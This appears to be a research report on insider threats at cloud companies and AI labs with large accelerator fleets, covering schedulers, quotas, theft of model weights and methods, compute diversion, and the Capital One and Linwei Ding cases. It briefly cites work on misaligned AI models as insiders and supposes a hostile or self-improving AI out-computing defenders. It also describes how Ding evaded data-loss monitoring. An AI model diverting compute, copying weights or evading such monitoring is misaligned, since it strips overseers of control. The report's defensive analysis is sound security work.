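# Insider threats at cloud companies and AI labs with large accelerator fleets

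## Who counts as an insider and what they can reach

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with authorised access to an organisation will harm it through that access, deliberately or carelessly. In the AI industry, a few companies hold most of the machines used to train and run the most capable models. Some are hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run very large data centres and rent computing to others. Others are AI labs, which develop frontier models on their own or rented machines. The machines contain accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it controls, and its staff run the fleet through software that can start, stop or reassign thousands of machines at once.

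### Four kinds of insider

In this report, an insider is a person who has, or recently had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information and could misuse it. This includes contractors and repair staff, but not a hacker who logs in with a stolen password. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines insiders more broadly, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The narrower definition is more useful here because the broader one, taken literally, includes anyone who knows a firm's pricing.

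The definition of an insider does not require ill will. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects the official US definitions, under which an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper is about AI models as insiders, but the definitions of human insiders it collects apply to any employer.

Malicious employees act on their own behalf. CISA describes some who want to get even over a missed promotion or bonus, and others who stole proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers.

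A recruited or coerced employee acts for someone else, often a foreign state or a criminal group. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) describes employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them to spy, and spies who pose as employees. These spies blur the category because they were never loyal to the employer. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some ran "laptop farms", collections of company laptops that let workers abroad appear to be in the United States.

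Careless employees mean no harm, but they may lose a storage device, put off a security update or hold a door open for a stranger. AI tools have added a new risk, which is that staff may expose sensitive information through systems their employer never approved. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists this among the warnings in the insider guide that the US agency CISA revised in September 2026.

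Former employees sometimes keep their credentials after they leave. When a company dismisses someone, the revised guide recommends removing physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment and allowing no unescorted visits afterwards. These steps restrict access, but a former engineer will still remember how the systems work.

In all four cases the damage depends heavily, though not only, on whether the person has privileged access, meaning permission to change systems or other people's permissions beyond what ordinary work needs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden tampering with AI models, cites press accounts of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, and concludes that even junior staff could be a substantial threat.

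### How a company runs its fleet

A request to use an accelerator passes through several layers of software before it reaches the hardware, and each layer has its own administrators.

The identity system records the identity and permissions of each employee, program and machine. Every other layer relies on these records, so anyone who can edit them can in effect grant themselves any other role.

The control plane is the software that creates, configures, assigns and shuts down machines, as distinct from the work running on them. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google built one. Borg divides machines into cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. Each cell has a central controller, and an agent program on every machine carries out the controller's instructions. With Borg's tools, one operations engineer could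 look after a few tens of thousands of machines. That figure is eleven years old and counts machines of every kind rather than accelerators specifically, but it shows how much equipment one person's login can reach.

The scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which machines and with what priority. When there aren't enough machines, it evicts low-priority jobs to make room for high-priority ones.

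A quota is the amount of computing a person or team may use. On Borg, it sets maximum quantities of processor, memory and disk at a given priority, typically for some months, and the controller immediately rejects a job that exceeds it. But every Borg user has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, though these jobs often wait because demand exceeds supply. Meta's scheduler for AI training, described in *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024), similarly lets a team over its quota submit work, which runs until something more important needs the machines. A job running beyond its team's quota is therefore ordinary, and by itself is weak evidence of misuse.

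A technician with physical access to one data-centre building can reach only part of a training job that spans several. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta has run single training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since it trained its Llama 4 model. Each building holds several "AI zones", with layers of switches connecting the racks inside it and further links connecting it to other buildings.

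### One training job, from request to running chips

Executives decide how much computing capacity is available for staff to request. At Meta, leadership reviews and approves a capacity plan, a central team orders the servers, and internal platforms allocate the capacity and meter its use. An executive who wanted computing for a private purpose could get it without direct access to these systems. They could approve an allocation for a project with a plausible name, and staff would carry it out as normal work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, concedes something similar about model releases in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026. He writes that the heads of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, and that Meta's board will now approve the safety criteria for Meta's own. He describes no equivalent check on who gets computing capacity.

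A researcher then writes the training program, chooses the data, signs in and submits the job, specifying how many GPUs it needs. The researcher therefore controls what the job does. The scheduler schedules the job based on resources, priority and location, and doesn't check whether the program trains the model it is supposed to train. A researcher could run private work inside a team's legitimate job, or plant a fault that spoils the results.

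The control plane checks the researcher's identity and the team's quota. A cluster administrator can interfere here by raising the quota or the job's priority, or by acting on someone else's job. Google's Borg, for example, lets some administrators delete or modify any job in a cell. Google handles quota outside Borg, as part of capacity planning, so one person can have power over jobs and another over quotas. In the Microsoft cluster that *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes, each group also had its own quota of GPUs, and the scheduler lent idle GPUs to groups that wanted more.

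Cloud platform engineers write and maintain the software that decides when and where accepted jobs run. In Meta's system, one global scheduler holds the queue of jobs, regional schedulers each work out where a job could run, and the system uses the best plan. The parts of a training workload have to start together, and Meta's training clusters are almost always full, so a large new job usually displaces other jobs. A change to the scheduling code affects every team at once. So does a change to a cluster's target size, which administrators set and a background program applies about every half hour. When an AI lab rents its machines, these engineers work for the hyperscaler, and the lab has neither hired nor vetted them.

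Finally, the cluster software launches the program on the assigned machines. On Borg, the median time from submitting a job to running a task was about 25 seconds. The running job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that includes the model's current weights, so that it can resume after a failure. Data-centre technicians replace broken parts and maintain cables, power and cooling. They can unplug, damage or remove hardware. Contractors may work at any of these stages, since vendors supply both software engineers and repair crews.

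Most of this leaves a record. Borg records every job submission and each task's detailed resource use in a read-only store that Google uses for billing and debugging. A diverted job would appear there under someone's name, but a person or program would have to check the records to catch it.

### Four harms

An insider can take information, divert compute, sabotage or stop systems, or copy model weights. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

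An insider can steal model weights or the methods that make training work. A company can keep the weights on a few secured servers, but the methods, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* calls algorithmic insights, are spread through code, documents and people's heads. Someone can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official quoted by Axios, says a rival can reuse stolen AI code almost at once, while a thief with stolen chip designs still has to build the chips.

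Model weights are more valuable to a thief, and the files are larger. According to RAND's 2024 study of the problem, whoever copies them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Zuckerberg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that it is relatively easy to steal models that fit on a thumb drive. He is right about the size. At two bytes per number, the 405 billion numbers in the Llama model he was releasing take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. It is harder to get permission to read the file and to move it out unnoticed. A thief also needs accelerators to run the model afterwards.

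Diverting compute means using the company's accelerators for a purpose it has not approved. No large files have to leave the company, so defences that detect such transfers would not catch it. It may also make copying weights unnecessary, because an employee who already has permission to use an unreleased model on company machines needs only more machine time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats internal models as an amplifier of insider threats because these powerful tools increase the damage one employee can do.

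Sabotage includes both halting a system and quietly corrupting it. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, is an old example of the first kind, and Pistillo and colleagues include him among their cases. He had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. Corruption is harder to detect. Security Today reports that the revised American guide includes warnings about privileged insiders who poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine describes the guide's new AI material more narrowly, as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive, so it is unclear how much weight the agency gives to the risk of insiders corrupting models.

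Access that allows one of these harms often does not allow another. Published accounts of schedulers do not list which permissions each job title has, so the pairings below are inferred from how the systems work and will vary by company.

| Role | Harm most directly in reach | What ordinary access usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Taking code and methods; corrupting a training run | Power over other teams' jobs and quotas |
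| Cluster administrator | Diverting compute; stopping jobs | A research reason to open code or weights |
| Cloud platform engineer | Diverting or stopping work across many clusters | The keys to a customer's encrypted data |
| Data-centre technician | Physical damage; removing hardware | A login that can start or change jobs |
| Contractor | Whatever the assigned task exposes | Access outside that task |
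| Executive | Assigning compute by instruction; taking plans | Hands-on permissions, so others must act |

Privileged access weakens these separations. An administrator who can modify any job could, in principle, alter one that already has permission to read the weights so that it copies them elsewhere. How well a company guards against this depends on whether a second person must approve such a change.

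### Compute as an advantage for defenders

Some people see the concentration of compute in a few legitimate companies as a protection. If hostile users or a hostile AI system get hold of a capable model, the companies and governments opposing them can run an equally good model on far more machines. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that institutions with more compute could check bad actors with less, as long as everyone had similar generations of models. He repeated the argument in the August 2026 essay and added that defenders will in some cases also have better models.

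TIME reported an objection from Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, that not all large actors are benevolent. Even a benevolent company faces the insider problem, because its compute helps the defence only as long as its staff cannot use it for other purposes.

A crude measure of the defenders' advantage is D/A, where D is the defenders' compute and A is the attackers'. If an insider diverts an amount x to the attackers, the advantage becomes (D − x)/(A + x). With D at 100 and A at 1, diverting one unit cuts the advantage from 100 to about 50, because it doubles the attackers' compute. Sabotage that disables the same unit leaves the advantage at 99. If stolen methods make each of the attackers' chips k times as productive, the advantage falls to D/(kA). Stolen weights could also erase any lead the defenders have in model quality.

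The ratio leaves out time, and an insider who controls machines for a weekend doesn't change the balance for a year. It also treats all compute as equally useful for defence, when most of a hyperscaler's fleet is running customers' work. A more serious problem comes from Zuckerberg's own claim that a self-improving AI system might get 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else while using a fraction of the world's compute. In the example above, a k of 100 makes the two sides equal before anyone diverts any compute.

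The defenders' advantage therefore depends partly on whether one employee, or a few acting together, could redirect enough of a company's compute for long enough to change the balance before anyone noticed, and on whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

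## The Capital One breach and the former Amazon engineer, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, broke into the accounts of companies that rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. She copied data from more than 30 organisations, including records on about 100 million people who had applied to the bank Capital One for credit cards. She also mined cryptocurrency on servers that other customers paid for. Thompson had left Amazon more than two years earlier and broke in from outside, so the case fits poorly under the label "insider attack", which people often give it. It is still relevant here because she took computing power as well as data, and because six years of court proceedings have left a detailed record of how she did it and how long it took anyone to notice.

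Thompson had been a systems engineer on Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3), which stores files for businesses, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), the majority and dissenting opinions from the appeal over her sentence. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), by the FBI agent in charge of the case, dates the job to 2015–16, based on a résumé she had posted online. The earliest intrusion in the *Superseding Indictment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), an earlier version of the charges that went to trial, was on 5 March 2019.

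### From a firewall fault to stored data

A web application firewall is a filter that blocks malicious requests to a website. Some AWS customers had misconfigured theirs, letting strangers send commands through them that a server would carry out. Thompson wrote a program that scanned millions of public internet addresses associated with AWS for such weaknesses.

Cloud servers often need to fetch files or call other services when no person is logged in, so the customer assigns the server a role, which is a named set of permissions. AWS then gives the server temporary credentials for that role. Until the credentials expire, anyone who holds them can use those permissions, and AWS treats their commands as the customer's own. Thompson's commands made the badly protected servers return their credentials to her.

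She collected credentials from at least 200 organisations this way and stole data from at least 30. Permissions probably explain part of the gap, since stolen credentials allow only what the role allows. The Capital One role, whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF is short for web application firewall), could list more than 700 storage folders and copy the contents of some of them. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not normally list folders.

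The firewall fault let Thompson in, but the permissions of the firewall's role determined how much she could take. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access needed for the current task. If the role had been unable to read customer files, the credentials she obtained through the fault would have been of little use.

Krebs on Security (2019) put the stolen Capital One data at nearly 30 gigabytes. Capital One had encrypted some fields or replaced them with stand-in values, which limited the damage. The stolen data likely included tens of millions of applications, in which the bank counted about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. Names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories had less protection.

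### Mining on other people's accounts

Cryptocurrency mining pays people whose computers solve mathematical puzzles, which takes a lot of computing power. Thompson used stolen credentials to create virtual servers in customers' accounts. A virtual server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. She installed mining software on them, sent the proceeds to her own digital wallet and deleted the evidence from the companies' logs. Amazon billed the customers, and Forrest wrote that their charges "skyrocket[ed]".

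This part of the case is closest to the diversion of compute described earlier. Thompson used Amazon's control plane as any customer would, without an administrator's login, and it created the servers because the credentials were valid. In the indictment, prosecutors argued that by sending commands to copy data she had implicitly presented herself as a user with permission to send them. Her requests for new servers relied on the same deception. Because she was using customers' credentials, she had to break into each victim's account separately, and could reach only what that customer's role allowed, not AWS as a whole.

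The indictment dates the mining from 10 March or earlier to 5 August 2019 or later. It names two victims for this charge, a maker of call-centre software and a maker of education software, and refers to others. The FBI arrested Thompson on 29 July, a week before the end of that period. The indictment gives no reason for the later date, but a rented server normally runs until someone shuts it down, so hers may have kept mining while she was in custody.

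It is hard to tell how much computing she took. Forrest does not give the number of servers or the total of the customers' extra bills, or say whether the machines contained accelerators. One known figure is the about $40,000 in mined cryptocurrency that Thompson withdrew from a wallet while awaiting trial. Investigators found the wallet only shortly before the trial.

Two other prosecutions give a rough ratio of victims' costs to miners' proceeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Joshua Armbrust, who pleaded guilty, ran up more than $45,000 in charges on a company's AWS account and sold the Ethereum he mined for a little over $7,000. An FBI official quoted by the department after Charles Parks III was sentenced said Parks stole more than $3.5 million worth of computing resources to mine about $1 million in cryptocurrency. Each dollar of cryptocurrency therefore cost the victims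 between about $3.50 and $6.40. At those rates, Thompson's $40,000 would correspond to roughly $140,000 to $260,000 of computing.

That estimate could easily be too low, because she may have mined more than she withdrew. It could also be too high, if the cryptocurrency gained value before she withdrew it. Still, the mining was probably a small part of the total harm, which Forrest put at $40 million or more.

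Most of the known cost fell on Capital One. The Treasury Department fined the bank $80 million for failing to protect the data, as Fortune (2022) reported, and the bank paid $190 million to settle customers' claims. The trial court ordered Thompson to pay $40.7 million in restitution. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*, Nick Brown, then the US attorney in Seattle, put the damage to companies and individuals at more than $250 million, but he did not break that figure down.

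### Four months to discovery

Capital One's own logs contained evidence of the theft, including an attempt to reach its data on 12 March 2019 and commands that listed and copied folders on 22 March. Some of the traffic came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. Between January and late July, the firewall's role accessed one of the copied files only when it was copied on 22 March. Once the bank knew where to look, it confirmed the theft in only two days, according to *United States v. Paige Thompson*, the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case.

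Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, when a stranger emailed its address for reporting security flaws and pointed to a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the misuse began with the copying on 22 March, the time to detection, from the start of misuse to its discovery, was 117 days.

Thompson did much to bring about her own discovery. The GitHub file held her commands and the list of Capital One's folders, and its web address included her full name. On 18 June she sent private messages about the theft to Kat Valentine, a cybersecurity professional, and threatened to distribute the data. In late June she posted a list of stolen files in a chat group, where another user told her not to go to jail. Valentine reported the breach to Capital One by email, and twelve days later FBI agents searched Thompson's home and arrested her. A thief who kept quiet might have gone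 undetected for much longer.

Weaker evidence suggests that somebody noticed the mining. Cryptonewz (2019), relaying a Forbes report, attributes to Thompson a message saying she had "lost a whole fleet of miners all at the same time" and suspected that someone was onto her. If the message is authentic, a customer or Amazon may have shut the servers down. That would not be surprising, because a new server shows up on somebody's bill, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. When an employee runs private work on their own company's machines, no outside customer receives a bill, so the company would have to question the usage itself.

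### One conviction and two sentences

A Seattle jury convicted Thompson in June 2022 after a seven-day trial and ten hours of deliberation. It found her guilty of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse but acquitted her of access-device fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Prosecutors told the jury she wanted data, money and something to brag about. Her lawyers argued that she had struggled with her mental health and never meant to profit from the data.

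Federal judges start from a recommended range of prison terms, which in fraud cases depends heavily on the financial loss. District Judge Robert Lasnik calculated a range of 168 to 210 months for the engineer. Prosecutors asked for 84 months, the probation office recommended 24, and the defence asked for no further time in custody. In October 2022 Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation, three of them in home detention, an alternative the probation office had also outlined.

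The judge called Thompson's crime terrible, but thought she deserved less punishment than a thief who immediately sells what they steal. He believed that she had been "tortured and tormented" by what she had done and would not reoffend. He took into account her autism, past trauma and mental health, and the difficulties she would face in prison as a transgender woman. He conceded that some people might see a 100-day sentence and decide the crime was worth the risk.

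The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the sentence by two votes to one in March 2025. Forrest, writing for the majority, held that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history. Thompson had bragged, encouraged others to hack and looked into ways of profiting from the data, and Forrest thought this ruled out the finding that she was tormented. The majority also thought probation too weak a deterrent for a crime that skilled people can commit from home and conceal. It faulted Lasnik for not addressing the $40,000 withdrawal, or evidence that Thompson had used a computer without permission before sentencing and lied about it. It also compared her with defendants in 5,208 federal theft, property destruction and fraud cases that year, whose sentences averaged 23 months even though the median loss was only about $161,000.

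Sung, in dissent, argued that her colleagues had substituted their own preferred sentence for the trial judge's. She thought they had misread his remark that Thompson was caught before doing "anything bad, or anything good", which she took to mean that Thompson had not yet done anything with the stolen data. Sung supported the finding that Thompson was tormented by quoting messages in which Thompson said she would prefer to die. She also pointed out that the sentence came with 26 conditions, including computer monitoring and a lie-detector test every three months, and that prosecutors had not produced the comparison figures until the appeal.

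Lasnik resentenced her in November 2025 and again imposed no further prison time. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-AWS Worker Behind Massive Hack Resentenced to Time Served* (2025), he admitted he had done "a poor job" of explaining the first sentence and made new findings. The new sentence was time served, five years of supervised release including three years of home confinement, 250 hours of community service, and the same restitution. The recommended range was by then 135 to 168 months, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, and prosecutors had again asked for 84 months.

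This time Lasnik accepted the appeals court's view that probation alone did not meet the goal of deterrence, but he concluded that other considerations outweighed the need for deterrence. Thompson had been unemployed and extremely depressed when she committed the crime and had not intended to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. She had complied with supervision in the end and had not reoffended in three years. He also doubted that she would receive proper medical care in prison under the current administration's order on transgender inmates.

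He also noted that she had not made money from the stolen data, but she did make money from the stolen computing power. The argument over how much harm she intended was mainly about the data, although the majority opinion counted the mining against her.

### Whether it was an insider attack

Thompson's former job at Amazon gave her no insider access, according to WIRED's *Everything We Know About the Capital One Hacking Case So Far*. She got in through faults in customers' firewalls. An insider needs current or recent authorised access, and hers had ended more than two years before the breach. She would qualify only under CISA's broader definition, which counts knowledge alone. Headlines have still mentioned her old job, including Burnson's *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (2022) and one from Bloomberg Law three years later.

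Prosecutors treated her as an outsider too. The main American computer-crime law forbids access "without authorization". According to a note on the case by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2022), the Supreme Court has described that clause as aimed at outside hackers. In *Van Buren*, an earlier case, the court found that a policeman who looked up data for an improper purpose did not break this law, because his employer had given him the login. Thompson's counts, by contrast, depended on her having no permission to use the accounts.

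Her lawyers asked Lasnik to dismiss those counts. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022) and later declined to reconsider. *More Evidence of the CFAA Post-Van Buren/hiQ Jurisprudential Anarchy*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts that decision with a Ninth Circuit ruling from the same spring that the ban does not apply to public websites because they are open to anyone. Thompson's targets also answered requests from the public internet, but they returned credentials that their owners never meant to publish.

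Her time at Amazon probably helped. She had worked on the storage service that held the stolen files, so she would have known how customers organise their folders and how permissions control access, which may have made the faults easier to recognise and exploit. But the appeals court's account does not attribute the break-ins to confidential knowledge. The addresses she scanned and the tools she used to hide her location were public, and AWS documents how its servers obtain credentials because customers need to know. A capable outsider could have done the same, and the hundreds of hours that prosecutors said she spent on the scheme suggest persistence more than secret information.

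In November 2019, less than four months after the arrest, Amazon introduced a second version of the service that gives servers their temporary credentials. The old version provided credentials in response to a single simple request, so a firewall that passed on a stranger's request could expose them. The new version requires a program to open a session and obtain a token before it can ask for credentials, and many misconfigured firewalls will not relay that exchange. Amazon kept the old version available, so customers had to turn it off themselves. The change makes credentials harder to steal, but a role with excessive permissions is still dangerous if someone obtains its credentials another way.

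Closing a departing employee's accounts would not have prevented any of this, so an employer has to fix weaknesses on the assumption that former staff know about them. The value of that knowledge depends on what outsiders can already learn. AWS documents its public service in detail, so a former employee has only a modest advantage over an experienced customer. An AI lab's internal tools for running its clusters are less widely known, and a former employee may remember an unrepaired flaw that no outsider could look up. But those tools are usually harder to reach from the internet than Capital One's servers were, so a former lab engineer would generally also need a way in, such as a forgotten account or a colleague who still works there.

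## Linwei Ding and Google's accelerator secrets, 2022 to 2026

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying internal documents on the company's AI data centres to a personal account. He was looking for work in China during that time and later founded a company there. Unlike Thompson, he was an employee at the time, and his job gave him permission to read such material. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions and sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding and the prosecutors are both appealing.

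### The documents and how he copied them

Ding joined Google in May 2019 after working at the chip-design firms Marvell and Cadence. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, particularly on making GPUs run efficiently for Google and its cloud customers. In February 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice described his job and the theft in a superseding indictment, which expanded the charges against him.

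Prosecutors sorted the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Two covered Google's TPUs, from the chip's internal workings to the design of whole TPU systems, and one covered Google's custom GPU machines. Two more covered the design of software that lets TPUs and GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves large amounts of data between machines so that the server's main processor doesn't have to.

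In the indictment, prosecutors called Google's scheduling software the Cluster Management System. Ding's own company later proposed to build a Cluster Management System too.

According to an account of the trial in The Wire China, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website, Moma, into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, 21 May 2022, and nearly 600 within about three months. He continued uploading files until 2 May 2023.

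Google's data loss prevention software monitored and logged certain transfers to and from its network. Prosecutors said that moving the material through Notes helped Ding escape immediate detection. The indictment does not explain how, but a tool that looks for copies of known documents could easily miss text pasted into a new PDF. Ding's habit of keeping copious work and personal notes in the same application since his first day may also have helped, because a large collection of them would not have looked odd.

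Reports of how much Ding took range from 105 documents to 14,000 files, mostly because they count different things. The government's final figure was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The first indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in March 2024, cited more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000. Some news reports still gave the 500 figure after the sentencing.

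Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The alleged secrets filled 2,425 pages, presumably the source of the "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a figure of 14,000 files, which is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages. By the final figures, the charges covered about 8% of the documents he took and 17% of the pages.

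### What Google noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from the indictment. The Wire China's account of the trial adds the size of the uploads, the events of August 2023 and the closing of the first investigation.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Uploaded the first 129 files | Logged the activity; no known response |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing startup | Did not know |
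| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | No known response |
| 2 May 2023 | Finished the first series of uploads | No known response |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai startup, and applied to an incubator | Did not know |
| August 2023 | Shared a product video from his work computer | Logged the activity; no known response |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Learned of it five weeks later |
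| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded 66 more files while in China | Detected the upload within six days |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge in California | Found out on 29 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator he was not leaving | Closed the case |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned, with effect from 5 January | Left his access in place |
| 29 December 2023 | Was still on the payroll | Learned of the pitch, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

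Ding's contract forbade outside work directly related to Google's business, and he never told the company about either startup. His five months in China should have been easier to notice, because Google told staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for people travelling to China. But prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether he had reported the trip or taken leave, so it may have looked legitimate.

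Ding left traces on Google's equipment in August 2023 while applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that runs a training programme for startups. He uploaded a demonstration video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. A MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors said that the technology in the video was Google's and that Ding created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met, to give himself a reference. After someone using that account agreed to a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop.

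The first alert came from the 66 files Ding uploaded in December, not from any of this. Some of the files contained information about employees, and Google's security staff worried that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video on 8 December at 9am California time, which was 1am in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he did not think Ding was in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case.

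On the same day, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it appear that he was there. Google compared badge scans with login locations and raised an "Impossible Location Signal" when they conflicted. This appears to be the sort of mismatch the signal was meant to catch, but nothing in the indictment indicates that it was triggered. Three weeks later, Google's investigators found camera footage from the building's entrance that showed the colleague with the badge.

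Google also had logs of the earlier uploads. If it had searched Ding's network history on 8 December, it would probably have found them, since a search on or about 29 December found them within days at most. Instead, Fuller relied on Ding's word about what he had kept. Ding's personal account still held more than 1,000 files, and later that month he downloaded the stolen trade secrets from it to his own computer.

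Google discovered the main theft only after a tip about Ding's Beijing pitch led it to search the history. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft, which is fair only for the 66 files.

Detection took 587 days, from 21 May 2022 to 29 December 2023, about five times as long as at Capital One. Ding had finished his first series of uploads 241 days before he was detected. FBI agents searched his home eight days after detection, on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

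### Whether the documents were trade secrets

The March 2024 indictment contained four counts of trade-secret theft. The 2025 version had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of document. The trial lasted 11 days.

A document counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it is valuable because others do not know it. Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents failed all three tests. Google's patents already described much of the technology, and one document labeled "Confidential" was a cartoon. Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, compared the documents to single pieces of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure.

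The defence's argument about how Google protected the documents was the most awkward for the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), the defence said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, some of which had no confidentiality notice. In the indictment, prosecutors had said Google restricted the trade secrets to a subset of employees whose duties related to them. Both statements could be true if the most sensitive documents were not among those open to so many employees. But if the defence's figure is right, Google was not applying least privilege to much of the material it later called secret. Tighter limits might not have stopped Ding, though, because much of what he took was close to his own work.

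The defence also accused prosecutors and Google of treating breaches of workplace rules as crimes. Krsulich told the jury that a person can be a bad employee without committing a crime. The defence said Ding had taken notes to help him remember his work and, like many Silicon Valley engineers, wanted to start a company before he quit. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

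Prosecutors agreed that leaving Google to start a business in China was legal. Their case depended on the copying and its timing. Ding took a video call with Rongshu's chairman in the same month he began uploading documents, and he had uploaded 55 of the 105 by about July 2022. He uploaded a second batch in 2023 while seeking money for the new company. Prosecutors told the jury that he added more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. Their expert witnesses testified that the material would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

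Ding's messages also weaken the claim that he misunderstood the rules. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell its engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that they applied to the documents, but not to a person's knowledge after leaving the job. That is a reasonable summary of what an engineer may take to a new employer. By then he had uploaded hundreds of the documents.

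Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place and refused a new trial. He wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

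### Why the espionage convictions failed

Chhabria doubted the espionage charges long before the verdict. In a pre-trial ruling quoted by Courthouse News Service, he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

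Timing made the case difficult for prosecutors because the thefts they charged ended in April 2023, while their evidence of contact with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December that year. In those months Ding met officials at a government-sponsored technology zone and discussed investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai. He also prepared an application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China match international computing infrastructure.

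At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer from these contacts what Ding had intended months earlier, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors replied that the plan to work with state bodies could date back to May 2022. They also noted that Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, after those contacts had begun. Chhabria thought Ding had already stolen the documents by then, and that moving them to another device was not a second theft. He added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as theft.

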